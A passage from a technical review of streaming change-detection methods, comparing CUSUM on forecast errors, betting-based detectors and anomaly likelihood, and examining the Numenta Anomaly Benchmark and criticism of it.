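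The paper concludes that its method raises far fewer false alarms than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples' distributions, or a test based on the Wasserstein distance, but the comparison does not establish this. In the wave example, the mean changes constantly, so it is unclear which alarms are false. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein tests were also repeated at every reading with no correction for repeated testing. The Wasserstein threshold came from pairs of samples with 50 readings each, while the monitor compared windows that started at 15 or 25 readings. Smaller samples differ more by chance, so this threshold was too low. The third competitor, the population stability index, raised very few alarms.

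In a second experiment, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reduced 295 telecom features to 54 principal components, ran HTM on each, and trained a neural network to combine the results. The network detected 90% of the outliers. However, the labels came from other algorithms. A reading counted as an outlier if at least 80% of the chosen detectors agreed, so the result measures agreement with those detectors. Without a false-alarm rate, it also does not show how usable the alarms would be.

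## Running CUSUM on forecast errors

Anomaly likelihood compares the average size of a forecaster's last few errors with a longer history. CUSUM can instead add up the same forecaster's errors, so that small errors in one direction accumulate into evidence of a change. The analyst fits the forecaster to reference data, estimates the mean and standard deviation of its errors on further normal data, and runs CUSUM on the standardised errors as readings arrive. Subtracting the forecast removes the predictable structure from the readings. Prewhitening is the simplest case, in which the forecast is a fixed fraction of the previous reading.

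### What remains after the forecast

Whether CUSUM raises an alarm on the eight readings depends on the forecaster. If the forecaster always predicts the reference mean of zero, the errors equal the readings, so CUSUM raises an alarm at the eighth, as it does on the readings themselves. If it predicts that each reading will equal the one before, the errors are −0.6, 1.7, −0.4, 0.7, −0.9, 1.4 and −0.6. These largely cancel, because their running total is the latest reading minus the first. On independent data, such errors have a standard deviation of 1.41. When the errors are divided by 1.41, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 peaks at about 0.7.

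Many forecasters lie between these extremes. Simple exponential smoothing moves each forecast a fraction α of the way towards the latest reading. After a lasting step, the first error contains the whole step, and each later error contains 1 − α times as much of it as the one before. With α = 0.2 and a step of two standard deviations, a CUSUM of the errors with k = 0.5 climbs on average to about 4 over six readings, then falls back without reaching the usual threshold of 5. A CUSUM of the raw readings would reach 5 in about four readings. A steady trend has a more lasting effect on the errors, because the forecasts never catch up. With the same α, if the stream rises by 0.1 standard deviations per reading, the forecasts end up lagging by a constant 0.5 standard deviations.

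As with prewhitening, an autoregressive forecaster with a fixed mean leaves 1 − φ times the original step in the errors, so the errors magnify the step if φ is negative. Wieringa (1998) compared two versions of Shewhart's rule on AR(1) data and found that applying it to forecast errors worked better when autocorrelation was negative, while applying it to raw readings with adjusted limits worked better when autocorrelation was positive.

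The choice between raw readings and forecast errors matters less for CUSUM. With φ = 0.5, the raw CUSUM described earlier took about 25 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. By the same approximation, a CUSUM tuned to the smaller shift in the forecast errors takes about 24 at the same ARL. Forecasting therefore helps little on a simple autocorrelated stream if the operator sets the raw threshold properly. It helps more with daily cycles and trends, which would otherwise require a very high raw threshold.

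Some changes alter the spread of the errors but leave their average at zero. The table assumes that, before the change, errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each entry gives the shift in the monitored quantity, measured in that quantity's standard deviations.

| Change | Shift in the error | Shift in the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts become biased by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
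| Forecasts become biased by 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Noise doubles | None | 2.1 |
| Noise halves | None | −0.53 |
| φ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | None | 0.71 |
| φ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | None | 0.27 |

Squaring the errors before running CUSUM makes changes in their spread detectable but makes a small bias harder to detect. An operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run CUSUM on both the raw and the squared errors, with thresholds set higher to allow for the extra false alarms.

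CUSUM on forecast errors can miss a change in the distribution of the inputs if the forecasts stay accurate. Suppose a forecaster predicts the average number of tokens in a chatbot's prompts from the average number of words. If the prompts become three times as long but the ratio of tokens to words stays the same, the errors remain small because the relation the forecaster learned still holds, even though the chatbot may be receiving prompts longer than any in its training data.

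### A test for when a forecaster needs attention

*Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) presents a framework for detecting when forecasts have become inadequate, motivated by the needs of organisations that rely on them for stock and staffing. A bias in the errors means the forecasts themselves need correcting. A change in the errors' variance can leave the forecasts unbiased but make their prediction intervals too narrow or too wide. The framework needs only the errors, so the forecasts can come from a statistical model, a neural network or a human expert.

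Their theory for changes in the mean makes two main assumptions about the forecaster. Before the change, its errors have a constant average, which need not be zero. After the change, that average moves by a constant amount, so the forecaster cannot fully adapt. The operator fits the forecaster once, collects m errors from a stable period, and starts monitoring. After k live readings, the statistic is

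Q(k) = (sum of the k live errors) − k × (mean of the m training errors)

D(k) = the largest value of |Q(k) − Q(a)| for any a from 0 to k

The maximum over a searches for the starting point of the change, as CUSUM's reset does. For the eight readings, with a training mean of zero, D ends at 8.1. Ordinary CUSUM ends at 5.1 because it subtracts 0.5 from each of the last six readings. A second version of D replaces each error with its squared distance from the training mean, so it responds to changes in either the mean or the variance. *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023) applies an earlier form of this squared version to the forecast errors for each flow, because operators usually do not know whether the mean or the variance will change.

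Without a reference value to reduce it, D grows even on normal data, so the alarm limit has to rise too. In the setting that Grundy and colleagues use, the limit is proportional to 1 + k/m, where k is the number of live readings and m the number of training errors. With 300 training errors, the limit is four times as high after 900 live readings as at the start, and detecting a given bias then takes at least four times as long. In return, the rising limit caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, here at 5%, though this figure becomes exact only as the training period grows indefinitely. The theory also gives the asymptotic distribution of the time to an alarm after a change.

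Exponential smoothing violates the second assumption because its errors return to zero after a step. (The published formula for this decay contains a sign error, but the conclusion is right.) Grundy and colleagues therefore recommend the squared version for such models. In one example, the noise around a trend increased at reading 400, and the squared test raised an alarm seven readings later.

Another example uses an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model, which predicts from past readings and past errors. The mean shifted at reading 400, and the test on the errors raised an alarm 19 readings later. The example favours the method because its autoregressive coefficient is −0.8 and, by the paper's formula, the shift in the errors is 1.5 times the shift in the data.

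In their main simulations, Grundy and colleagues used seasonal data, with 300 readings for training and a change at the hundredth live reading. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and compared tests on forecast errors with a CUSUM on the squared raw data. Tests on the errors of an ARMA forecaster detected a shift in the mean much faster than the raw-data CUSUM, and also detected a new trend sooner. When the autoregressive coefficient changed, all methods did better if the change strengthened the dependence, which is consistent with the last two rows of the table above.

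The comparison with raw data unfairly favours forecast errors, because the raw CUSUM made no allowance for the seasons. In the simulation of a shift in the mean, the seasonal pattern alone has a standard deviation more than three times that of the random shocks, and the raw test treated all of it as noise. Subtracting a baseline for each month first would have made the comparison fairer. In the simulations with a changing coefficient, the false-alarm rates stayed below 7.5%, which Grundy and colleagues call conservative. But that figure covers only the first 100 live readings, while the nominal 5% is supposed to cover monitoring that continues indefinitely.

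The framework's practical advantage is clearest when the alternative is refitting the model after every possible change point. Grundy and colleagues' example is the monthly share of emergency admissions in England that involve gallstones. Refitting a yearly seasonal model would require at least 24 months of new data. They instead fitted a model to the data up to 2013, used its errors from the next three years as the baseline, and began monitoring in 2016. The squared test raised an alarm two months after the change that an earlier retrospective analysis had found, and the test on the errors themselves took four months. This is a single series, and 36 training errors are few for a limit derived from long samples.

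In their other application, Grundy and colleagues had only the forecast errors for parcel volumes at one Royal Mail delivery office, not the forecasts or the volumes. With July to October 2020 as the baseline, both tests raised an alarm on 2 December, when the errors became larger and more variable. The researchers interpret this as the start of the Christmas peak, but they had no independent date to check it against.

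### Clipped errors and their squared deviations

When nobody knows how the errors will change, another option is to learn their likelihood ratio. *Stacked Residuals of Dynamic Layers for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2022) combines a neural forecaster with a CUSUM whose likelihood ratio is estimated from two neighbouring windows of errors. The method matched or beat the other detectors tested on six benchmarks, but it was highly sensitive to the window lengths. It has no rule for setting the threshold from a desired false-alarm rate. The later window also includes the error being scored, which can push the sum upward on normal data.

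Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, avoid estimating a ratio. They train a forecaster or an autoencoder on normal data only. The error e is the sum of the squared differences between the reading's features and the model's output. They cap it at a limit C, the 95th percentile of the errors on normal validation data. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the capped errors on normal data, each reading contributes

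φₜ = (eₜ − μ)² − σ²

This averages zero before a change. Afterwards, its average is the increase in the variance of e plus the square of the change in its mean. The sum is then

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + φₜ − c)

with an alarm when W reaches h. The constant c plays the part of CUSUM's reference value. The operator sets it to half the smallest average of φ worth detecting.

Because the cap limits how far φ can vary, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos can bound the ARL without knowing the distribution of the errors. On normal data, each step lowers the unreset sum by c on average. A standard inequality for bounded variables then limits the chance that the sum ever climbs from zero to h to e^(−λh), where λ = c/(2C⁴). The monitor must therefore go through at least e^(λh) excursions from zero, on average, before a false alarm, and each lasts at least one reading. Setting this number equal to the target ARL gives

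h = 2C⁴ × log(ARL)/c

If φ averages Δ after the change, the average delay is at most (h + 4C² − c)/(Δ − c), provided Δ exceeds c.

The simplest version of the proof requires independent errors, but an appendix shows it is enough that the past cannot be used to predict whether the next φ will be above or below zero. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos argue that a good forecaster nearly meets this condition, since it has already used whatever was predictable. But φ involves the square of the error's deviation, so the condition also rules out predictable changes in the errors' spread. A service whose traffic is more erratic by day than by night would violate it even if every forecast were unbiased.

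The published threshold is also inconsistent with the delays reported in the experiments. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos set c to 0.4C throughout. Since e lies between 0 and C, each reading can add at most C² − c to the sum. For a target ARL of 5,000, the sum therefore needs at least 68 readings to reach the h given by the formula, whatever the value of C. The reported delays are 18 to 25 readings, so the experiments must have used a lower threshold or a different error from the one defined in the paper. The theorem as printed therefore does not guarantee the false-alarm rates in those experiments, and the evidence for them has to come from the simulations.

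Simulation is a reasonable way to set the initial threshold. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a CUSUM on a neural network's standardised forecast errors, with k = 0.5 and the sign reversed for droughts. The errors are skewed and autocorrelated, so the method sets the threshold by resampling segments of held-out normal weather.

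### Tracking a manoeuvre

In their main change-detection experiment, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos simulated a target that climbs in a steady helix and switches to an accelerating spiral at step 50. An extended Kalman filter predicted each position by combining a model of the normal motion with noisy position measurements. They ran 1,000 simulations of up to 200 steps and aimed for an ARL of 5,000 where the method allowed it.

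One competitor tests whether each reading's nearest neighbours fall on the same side of a possible change point. The other, Scan-B, compares recent blocks of data with reference blocks using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two readings. The table shows some of the settings tested. The average delay excludes missed changes.

| Detector | Data | Alarms before the change | Average delay | Missed |
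|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, window of 20, 3 neighbours | Raw positions | 0.0% | 30.8 | 14.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, window of 20, 3 neighbours | Filter errors | 0.5% | 20.9 | 25.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, window of 20, 5 neighbours | Filter errors | 3.5% | 29.7 | 13.0% |
| Scan-B, blocks of 5 | Filter errors | 0.0% | 44.5 | 3.3% |
| Scan-B, blocks of 10 | Filter errors | 0.0% | 20.6 | 0.5% |
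| Scan-B, blocks of 20 | Filter errors | 0.0% | 20.8 | 0.0% |
| Scan-B, blocks of 30 | Filter errors | 0.0% | 26.0 | 0.0% |
| CUSUM on clipped errors | Filter errors | 0.0% | 20.5 | 0.0% |

The new CUSUM clearly beats the nearest-neighbour test, while a well-tuned Scan-B is only a fraction of a step slower. But Scan-B's delay depends on the block size, and an operator would need examples of the change to choose the best one. The CUSUM used the same rules for C and c in every experiment and needs only one simple update per reading.

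Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos left Scan-B on raw positions out of the comparison, along with two methods based on principal components and related linear projections, because all three failed. Scan-B failed because a moving target is always far from where it was a block earlier, so normal flight looks like a change. One of the projection methods was the detector of Qahtan and colleagues. Its change score began rising before the manoeuvre, while its adaptive threshold grew too high for the score to cross. These methods assume that normal data has a stable distribution, but the coordinates of a moving object do not. The result therefore gives little evidence of how principal components would perform on the filter's errors.

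Two further experiments provide a rough check on false alarms. In the first, 50 records of normal network traffic preceded 150 records of a cyberattack. The CUSUM detected every attack, after 18.5 records on average, and raised a false alarm in 1.2% of the 1,000 runs, or about once per 4,200 normal records. In the second, a simulated chaotic system changed its equations at step 100. The CUSUM detected every change, after 24.5 steps on average, and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of runs, or about once per 4,000 normal steps. Both rates are near the target of one in 5,000. A threshold from the worst-case formula should have produced far fewer false alarms, another sign that the experiments did not use that formula.

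### Raw observations against model errors

To test whether the model is necessary, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos repeated the network experiment without it. They reduced each record to a single number and applied the same clipping, squaring and CUSUM. In one version, the number was the length of the vector of standardised features. In the other, it was the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal correlations between features.

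| Number monitored | Alarms before the attack | Average delay | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the standardised record | 0.67% | 51.8 | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67% | 61.7 | 32.9% |
| Autoencoder's error | 1.2% | 18.5 | 0% |

The paper's conclusion that the raw tests cannot detect the change is true only of the first test. The Mahalanobis version detected two-thirds of the attacks, although it took more than three times as long as the test on the autoencoder's errors. Allowing for linear correlations therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement.

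Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos attribute the rest to predictable dynamics that remain in raw data. That explanation does not fit this experiment, because the autoencoder reconstructs each record without using earlier ones. Its advantage must come from what it learned about how the features within a record relate to each other. The ablation omits the reconstruction error of ordinary principal components (the Q statistic), which would have shown whether that required a neural network. The experiments also omit an ordinary CUSUM on the errors, which would show how much the squared deviation adds.

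### Clean baselines and shrinking errors

All these methods need a baseline of normal errors, which should come from data the forecaster was not trained on. A flexible network fits its training data more closely than new data, so a baseline from the training errors would make every later reading look worse than normal. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos assume that the operator has enough normal data to estimate μ and σ² almost perfectly, and leave the effect of estimation error to future work. The constant c absorbs small errors in these estimates, but if c is too small, the sum drifts upward on normal data.

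Faults in the reference data hide later faults of the same kind. The model learns to predict or reconstruct them, so its errors on them shrink. If more than 5% of the validation readings still have fault-sized errors, the cap C becomes fault-sized too. With c fixed at 0.4C, doubling C multiplies the threshold in the formula by eight, but the most that one reading can add rises only about fourfold when C is large. Because the monitor raises no alarm, an operator cannot discover the problem from it and has to check the reference data by other means.

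Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos warn that their test cannot detect changes that make the errors smaller or less variable. The formula for φ implies that the test misses fewer of these changes than they suggest, because it squares the change in the mean and so counts a fall as well as a rise. Suppose a data feed freezes and every prediction becomes perfect. If the stream has one feature with normally distributed errors, the variance of e falls by more than the square of its mean, so φ averages less than zero and the monitor raises no alarm. With ten independent features of this kind, the squared change in the mean exceeds the lost variance and the sum rises. A second CUSUM that accumulates decreases in e would detect the freeze in the single-feature case.

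## The methods compared at equal false-alarm rates

CUSUM's threshold h, Mann–Kendall's significance level alpha and anomaly likelihood's ε all control how readily a monitor raises an alarm, but on different scales. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a one-sided CUSUM has an ARL of 931 on independent, normally distributed readings. An alpha of 5% limits false positives per window, not per reading. If the window holds 20 independent readings and moves forward one at a time, the ARL could be anywhere from about 30 to 400 readings, depending on how often overlapping windows agree. In the earlier example of a forecaster that completely misses a random 1% of inputs, ε = 10⁻⁵ gives an ARL of about 1,260 under the corrected formula and more than 80 million under the published one.

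A comparison at default settings would therefore mostly show which method has the most conservative default. No published study appears to have tested all three methods on the same data, at equal average run lengths (ARLs) or otherwise, so any comparison has to combine calculations with experiments on one or two methods at a time.

### Calibrating each method to the same ARL

An operator can make the comparison on a particular stream as follows:

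1. Choose the false-alarm rate in units of time. One false alarm every 30 days is an ARL of 720 for a monitor of hourly readings but only 30 for a monitor of daily totals.
2. Set aside normal data that played no part in fitting the baseline or the forecaster. Turn these data into long streams by block resampling or simulation, as described earlier.
3. Run each complete monitor, including any smoothing and learning, until its first alarm. Adjust the threshold until the average wait matches the target.
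4. Check the thresholds on normal data from another period.
5. Insert changes of known size at known times, and record the delays, the alarms that came before the change, and the changes that each monitor missed.

The same runs can be used to test every threshold, because the threshold does not affect a monitor's statistic before the first alarm. The operator only has to record when the statistic first passes each level. For anomaly likelihood, the number of standard deviations is better to record than L, because a computer rounds L to exactly 1 beyond about eight standard deviations. Mann–Kendall cannot match a target ARL exactly, because S moves in steps of 2. With a window of 20 readings, moving the threshold by one step changes the ARL by roughly a fifth.

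The time to a false alarm has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so 400 runs estimate the average run length (ARL) with a standard error of about 5%. If the ARL is 1,000 readings, those runs need about 400,000 readings in total. A real record of 10,000 normal readings would contain only about ten false alarms, which raises the standard error to about 30%. Resampling the record provides more readings, but they won't include kinds of normal behaviour that the record lacks.

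The average delay can be misleading if it excludes missed changes. Mann–Kendall and anomaly likelihood both lose the evidence of a step change after a while, so they tend to detect the change early or not at all. One remedy is to count each missed change as a delay lasting until the end of the test.

### Capping the chance of any false alarm

A detector with a high ARL can still raise a false alarm early, but Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on the probability of this for their own detector. If its threshold guarantees an ARL of at least A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m/A. With A = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in a trial of 50 readings is at most 5%.

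Capping the chance of ever raising a false alarm is stricter still, and betting is one way to do it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each reading that the stream has changed. The odds are fair, so the gambler gains nothing on average if there has been no change. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

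The likelihood ratio is a fair bet of this kind because its average on normal data is 1. For a shift of one standard deviation, each reading x multiplies the stake by e^(x − 0.5). The table shows the results for the eight readings used earlier.

| Reading | x | Multiplier | One dollar staked at the start | A new dollar staked before every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
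| 2 | −0.4 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.23 | 0.67 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 7.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 24.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 3.67 | 31.2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.95 | 18.2 | 159 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.72 | 49.4 | 436 |

The single dollar grows past $20 at the eighth reading, so a monitor that caps its lifetime chance of a false alarm at 5% raises an alarm there. But this bet works well only for early changes, because a long normal period reduces the dollar to almost nothing, just as it lowers a cumulative sum that has no reset.

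Staking a new dollar before every reading avoids that problem. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show that raising an alarm when the total wealth reaches A guarantees an ARL of at least A. On the eight readings, a monitor with A = 400 raises an alarm at the eighth, and one with A = 1,000 raises none. The guarantee is conservative, since a standard approximation puts the actual ARL for A = 400 at about 700. The lifetime cap on the probability of a false alarm no longer holds, because the gambler keeps adding money and the total will eventually reach any threshold by chance.

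Saha and Ramdas restore the cap by giving every possible starting time a weight in advance, with the weights summing to one. Later starting times get smaller weights, so later changes take longer to detect. Based on the leading terms of their formulas, a detector with an ARL of 1,000 needs about 14 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A detector with a lifetime cap of 5% needs about 27 if the shift follows 500 normal readings, and about 39 if it follows 50,000.

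These formulas assume a long normal period before the change, which a detector needs if it has to learn the baseline from the stream. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on how well any detector can do without such a period. If a one-standard-deviation shift comes after only two normal readings, as it may have in the eight-reading example, a detector with a 5% lifetime false-alarm cap has at most a 57% chance of ever raising an alarm. The gambler in the table did better because it was given the baseline in advance.

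Without that knowledge, the version that guarantees only an ARL can still be fairly quick. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations, the shift came after 500 normal readings and the guaranteed ARL was 1,000. Their detector took an average of 17.3 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals. An ordinary two-sided CUSUM with a known baseline and the same ARL would take about 12 readings.

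### Bets without known distributions

Betting also works when the densities are unknown. If the readings lie between fixed limits and their normal mean is at most μ, the gambler can multiply the stake by 1 + λ(x − μ) after each reading x, with λ small enough to keep the result positive. Shin and colleagues point out that many common methods need a good simulator or a long normal history to set their threshold, whereas this one does not. They demonstrated it on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and looking for a rise in the mean from −1 or below to above 1. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, the monitor raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

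The mean of the next reading must not exceed μ, whatever the earlier readings were, but the readings need not be independent. An autocorrelated stream breaks this condition. If φ = 0.5 and the latest reading is two standard deviations above the baseline, the next will be one standard deviation above it on average, so the gambler can profit even though nothing has changed. Betting on forecast errors instead would restore the guarantee if the forecaster removes the predictable part.

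A *conformal test martingale* tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets that new readings will rank unusually among earlier ones. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) mentions these martingales among methods for change detection. Like the rank tests described earlier, they require every ordering of the normal readings to be equally likely.

### Learning what to bet on

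For text and images, the hard part is choosing a quantity to monitor. A narrow choice may miss the change that occurs, while a broad one reacts slowly to everything. Zhou and colleagues let the monitor learn the quantity as it goes. Before each new observation arrives, the monitor estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell the observations before that point from those after it. It then scores the new observation with the classifier and subtracts the average score of 30 normal examples. The result r updates the total wealth M:

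Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + 0.5rₜ)

The monitor fixes the classifier before the new observation arrives and never trains it on the 30 examples. If nothing has changed, r should therefore average about zero, whichever classifier is used. Since scores run from 0 to 1, no observation can multiply the stake by more than 1.5. Starting from zero, M takes at least 12 observations to reach a threshold of 300.

This detector does not cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because it adds a new dollar at each step. Its ARL guarantee is also approximate, because the monitor has to estimate the average score of normal examples, and the guarantee holds only as the number of those examples grows indefinitely. The proof assumes independent observations.

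Zhou and colleagues tested four shifts. The share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Yellow bills became more common in one set of bird photographs, and white crowns in another. The fourth test used clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after its vendor updated the model, together with the doctors' edits.

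Apart from an idealised monitor that knew the true shift, the fastest monitors in every test were adaptive. On the reviews, the fastest of these used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. On the clinical notes, where the update changed the overall structure, a classifier trained on embeddings was faster than the questions alone. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the ambience shift was surprisingly slow, because the description's direction in the embedding space did not quite match that of the actual shift.

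The comparison used equal nominal ARLs, but the actual ARLs may have differed. In simulations with 30 normal examples, the actual ARL was always at least the target and sometimes far above it. Because of the cost, the researchers did not separately check the false-alarm rate of the language-model version. Its runs on the clinical notes cost a median of $13.59 each.

An ARL averaged over many sets of normal examples can also hide sets that lead to more frequent false alarms, as Gandy and Kvaløy found for CUSUM. One of the simulations used a fixed score with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the average of a set of 30 examples were one standard error too low, every r would be too high, and an ARL of 300 would fall by roughly half.

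### Which changes each method detects

The next table compares the three original methods at similar ARLs. D marks an entry derived from the method's formula, and M marks one supported by measurements on simulated or real data.

| Change | CUSUM on the readings | Mann–Kendall on a sliding window | Anomaly likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Only if it is large enough to cross h by itself (D) | No, because one of 20 readings affects only 19 of 190 pairs (D) | On a predictable stream, where one bad forecast stands out (D, M) |
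| Lasting step | Yes, because every later reading adds evidence (D, M) | Temporarily, until the new level fills the window (D) | Temporarily, until the forecaster or the error history adapts (D) |
| Slow trend | Yes, once the level is more than k above the baseline (D) | Yes, because rising pairs accumulate across the window (D) | Poorly, because each reading is close to the last (D) |
| Variance | Only if it sums a measure of spread, such as squared readings (D) | No, because wider symmetric scatter favours neither rises nor falls (D) | Yes for an increase, which makes the errors larger (D) |
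| Correlation between features | Only on a combination of features, such as their difference (D) | Only on a combination whose level changes, such as a product (D) | Only if the forecaster predicts one feature from another (D) |
| Temporal order | Indirectly, because stronger autocorrelation brings more alarms (D, M) | Indirectly, for the same reason (D, M) | Yes if the forecasts get worse, though it missed a frequency change in a finely sampled wave (M) |

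Most entries in the table are derived because the experiments leave many gaps. The rows on variance and correlation show that the choice of input can matter more than the choice of method.

When anomaly likelihood scores absolute errors, it loses the direction of a change in level, and calibration cannot recover it. If the forecaster always predicts the normal mean, the absolute error keeps only about a third of the information about a shift of one standard deviation, so even the best possible test on absolute errors would take about three times as long as CUSUM to detect it at a high ARL. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the absolute error keeps only about a tenth of the information.

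A change in temporal order is easier to detect with a method designed for it. Saha and Ramdas include a betting detector for a stream of zeros and ones in which each value depends on the one before. Suppose the values start out as independent fair coin tosses, and later each has an 80% chance of repeating the previous one. Half of them are still ones, so monitoring their average would not reveal the change. Saha and Ramdas's detector would need about 36 values to detect it at an ARL of 1,000, according to the leading term of their formula and given a long normal period.

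When all three methods run together, tripling each one's in-control ARL keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below that of a single method at its original setting. For a CUSUM aimed at a shift of one standard deviation, this adds only about two readings to the detection delay.

### Data, computation and explanations

The methods also differ in what they need from the operator and in what an alarm reveals.

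| Method | Memory | Work per reading | Normal data needed | What an alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | One number per sum | One addition and a reset | Hundreds of readings or more for the mean and spread | Direction and approximate starting time |
| Mann–Kendall, window of 20 | 20 readings | 38 comparisons | None for S, but a long record to set the threshold | Direction and consistency of the trend |
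| Sequential-rank CUSUM | All readings since the start | One search of a sorted list | None, but early changes are hard to detect | Direction and approximate starting time |
| Anomaly likelihood with HTM | The forecaster and 8,000 scores | About 8 milliseconds on a 2016 laptop | Enough to train the forecaster and fill the history | Only that forecasts became worse, or better in the released code |
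| Betting with a learned classifier | All observations and the normal examples | Retraining a classifier | About 30 examples, plus a normal start-up period | The features or questions that separate old from new |

The figure of 8 milliseconds per reading comes from Ahmad and Purdy, who also estimated that one server could run about 5,000 HTM models on streams with a reading every five minutes. Computation is therefore rarely a reason to reject anomaly likelihood, although calibrating it can be slow. If each run must first fill an 8,000-score history, 400 runs at an ARL of 1,000 take about eight hours at that speed. Saving a copy of the model with a full history and starting each run from it would cut this to less than an hour.

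Zhou and colleagues caution that the question their language model produces as an explanation may only be correlated with the cause. The hospital's operations team still found the questions more useful than an alarm based on embeddings alone.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

For several years, the main evidence for anomaly likelihood was a benchmark from the company that invented it. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), a collection of 58 series with about 365,000 readings. Most of the series are real, including server loads, machine temperatures and mentions on Twitter, and a few are artificial. People labelled the anomalies according to written rules. A blog post by someone who entered the benchmark, *attempting nab* (2016), gives the number of labels as 116.

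Each detector can learn from the first 15% of a series without penalty. It is then scored on its first alarm inside a window centred on each labelled anomaly. The windows in a series together cover a tenth of its length, so a series of 4,000 readings with two anomalies has two windows of 200 readings each. The score is nearly full at the start of the window, about 85% at the label and zero at the end. This rewards early warning, but a lucky alarm 90 readings before the anomaly can also score higher than a prompt detection.

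Alarms outside the windows lower the score. In the worked example, a false alarm subtracts 0.11 points and a very early detection adds almost 1, so one such detection offsets about nine false alarms. Two other scoring profiles penalise false alarms or missed anomalies more heavily. The final score is 0 for a detector that never raises an alarm and 100 for a perfect one.

NAB's software searches for the threshold that gives each detector its highest score on the full set of labelled data, so it does not compare detectors at equal false-alarm rates. In the first results, HTM with anomaly likelihood scored 64.7, Twitter's detector 47.1 and Etsy's Skyline 35.7. HTM flagged one reading in 945, Twitter's detector one in 597 and Skyline one in 315. Some of those alarms were correct, but the false-alarm rates probably still differed greatly.

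The most useful result for judging anomaly likelihood is a comparison of HTM with and without it, which Numenta includes in the benchmark's documentation.

| Detector | Standard score | Score when false alarms cost more | Score when misses cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM with anomaly likelihood | 70.1 | 63.1 | 74.3 |
| HTM with raw anomaly scores | 53.6 | 34.2 | 61.9 |
| Rolling normal distribution | 39.6 | 20.9 | 47.4 |
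| Bayesian change-point detector | 17.7 | 3.2 | 32.2 |
| Random | 11.0 | 1.2 | 19.5 |

Anomaly likelihood improved the score most when false alarms carried a larger penalty, which fits its purpose of ignoring isolated bad forecasts on noisy streams. The scoreboard has no entry for CUSUM or Mann–Kendall. Its Bayesian change-point detector is a poor substitute for either, since Ahmad and Purdy attribute its low score to strong assumptions about how the readings are distributed. HTM led at first, but a later scoreboard reproduced by Ecosyste.ms ranks a detector called ARTime first, with a score of 74.9.

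### Wu and Keogh's criticism

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that researchers should abandon NAB and three other popular collections. Their best-known NAB example, the series of New York taxi journeys, has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only these unlabelled events would be scored as a complete failure. Wu and Keogh also attribute the marathon anomaly to the clocks going back on the same day.

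Their second objection is that many of the problems are too easy. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark with a single line of code, typically one that flags unusually large jumps between neighbouring readings. They say that most of NAB's series are equally easy, but the paper shows only one example. They also complain that some collections contain implausibly many anomalies, and that anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data cluster near the end of a series, so a detector can guess where they are.

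Numenta does not seem to have published a formal reply, but users discussed the paper on its forum in a thread titled *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. One objected that NAB requires the same settings on all 58 series, so a line of code tailored to one series proves little. This objection is fair, because Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for separate constants for each Yahoo series, but it does not answer the complaint about the labels themselves. Another user dismissed the paper at first, but decided this had been too harsh after looking at the taxi data and corresponding with one of the paper's authors.

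Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series, and the detector only has to locate it. This makes scores easy to interpret, but it removes the decision about whether to raise an alarm at all. A detector could locate every anomaly and still raise too many false alarms to be usable on a live stream. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that researchers have to test for false alarms separately.

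### Benchmarks since 2024

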